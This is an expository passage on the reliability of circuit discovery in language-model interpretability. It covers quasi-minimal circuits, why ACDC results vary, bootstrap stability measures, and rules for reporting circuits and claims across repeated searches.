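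Counting the circuits that work is hard too, so an analyst generally can't calculate how many alternatives a search has missed.

An easier goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and has at least one neuron known to be essential to it. An analyst can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change still works, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. The other neurons may or may not be essential. Removing neurons in a different order may lead to a different circuit.

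Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC sometimes gives useful results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Because it is fast, it is unlikely to solve the harder problem in general. This helps explain why its circuits can contain surplus edges and vary with the settings. But the proofs concern the worst case, and trained language models might have structure that makes the search easier. We can't tell from the proofs how far a particular circuit in GPT-2 is from the smallest one.

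Even with unlimited computing power, a search could find more than one smallest circuit. In the four-neuron network above, both routes have two neurons and no single neuron is enough, so an exhaustive search would return both routes.

### Measuring and reporting the spread

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting how much the circuits' edges and error rates vary. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The index gives every edge equal weight, so it can be low even when the important edges recur and only edges that hardly matter change.

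Repeating a search can also improve the result. Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. Repetition takes a lot of compute with ACDC, since their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours each, but faster methods need less. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG, also substantially reduces the variation between samples.

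A search repeated with a new seed or resampled prompts still relies on the same assumptions. EAP, for example, may miss the same important edge on every sample, so its circuits would be stable but wrong. Repeating the search with a method that uses real ablations could reveal the missing edge.

When two searches return different circuits, the analyst can run each circuit on the other's prompts and test whether the edges unique to one circuit help on both sets of prompts. These tests should keep only the selected edges. In the copying study, keeping every outgoing edge from each selected component raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which made an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

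Mahale proposes a rule for reporting conclusions as well as edges. The analyst lists the defensible settings in advance, publishes the program that turns a circuit into a claim, and reports the share of settings that support the most common claim. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings must agree. In Mahale's experiment, 41% did. Nobody has to decide which setting is correct, but the result depends on which settings the analyst includes. A hundred variants of one method could produce agreement without adding much independent evidence.
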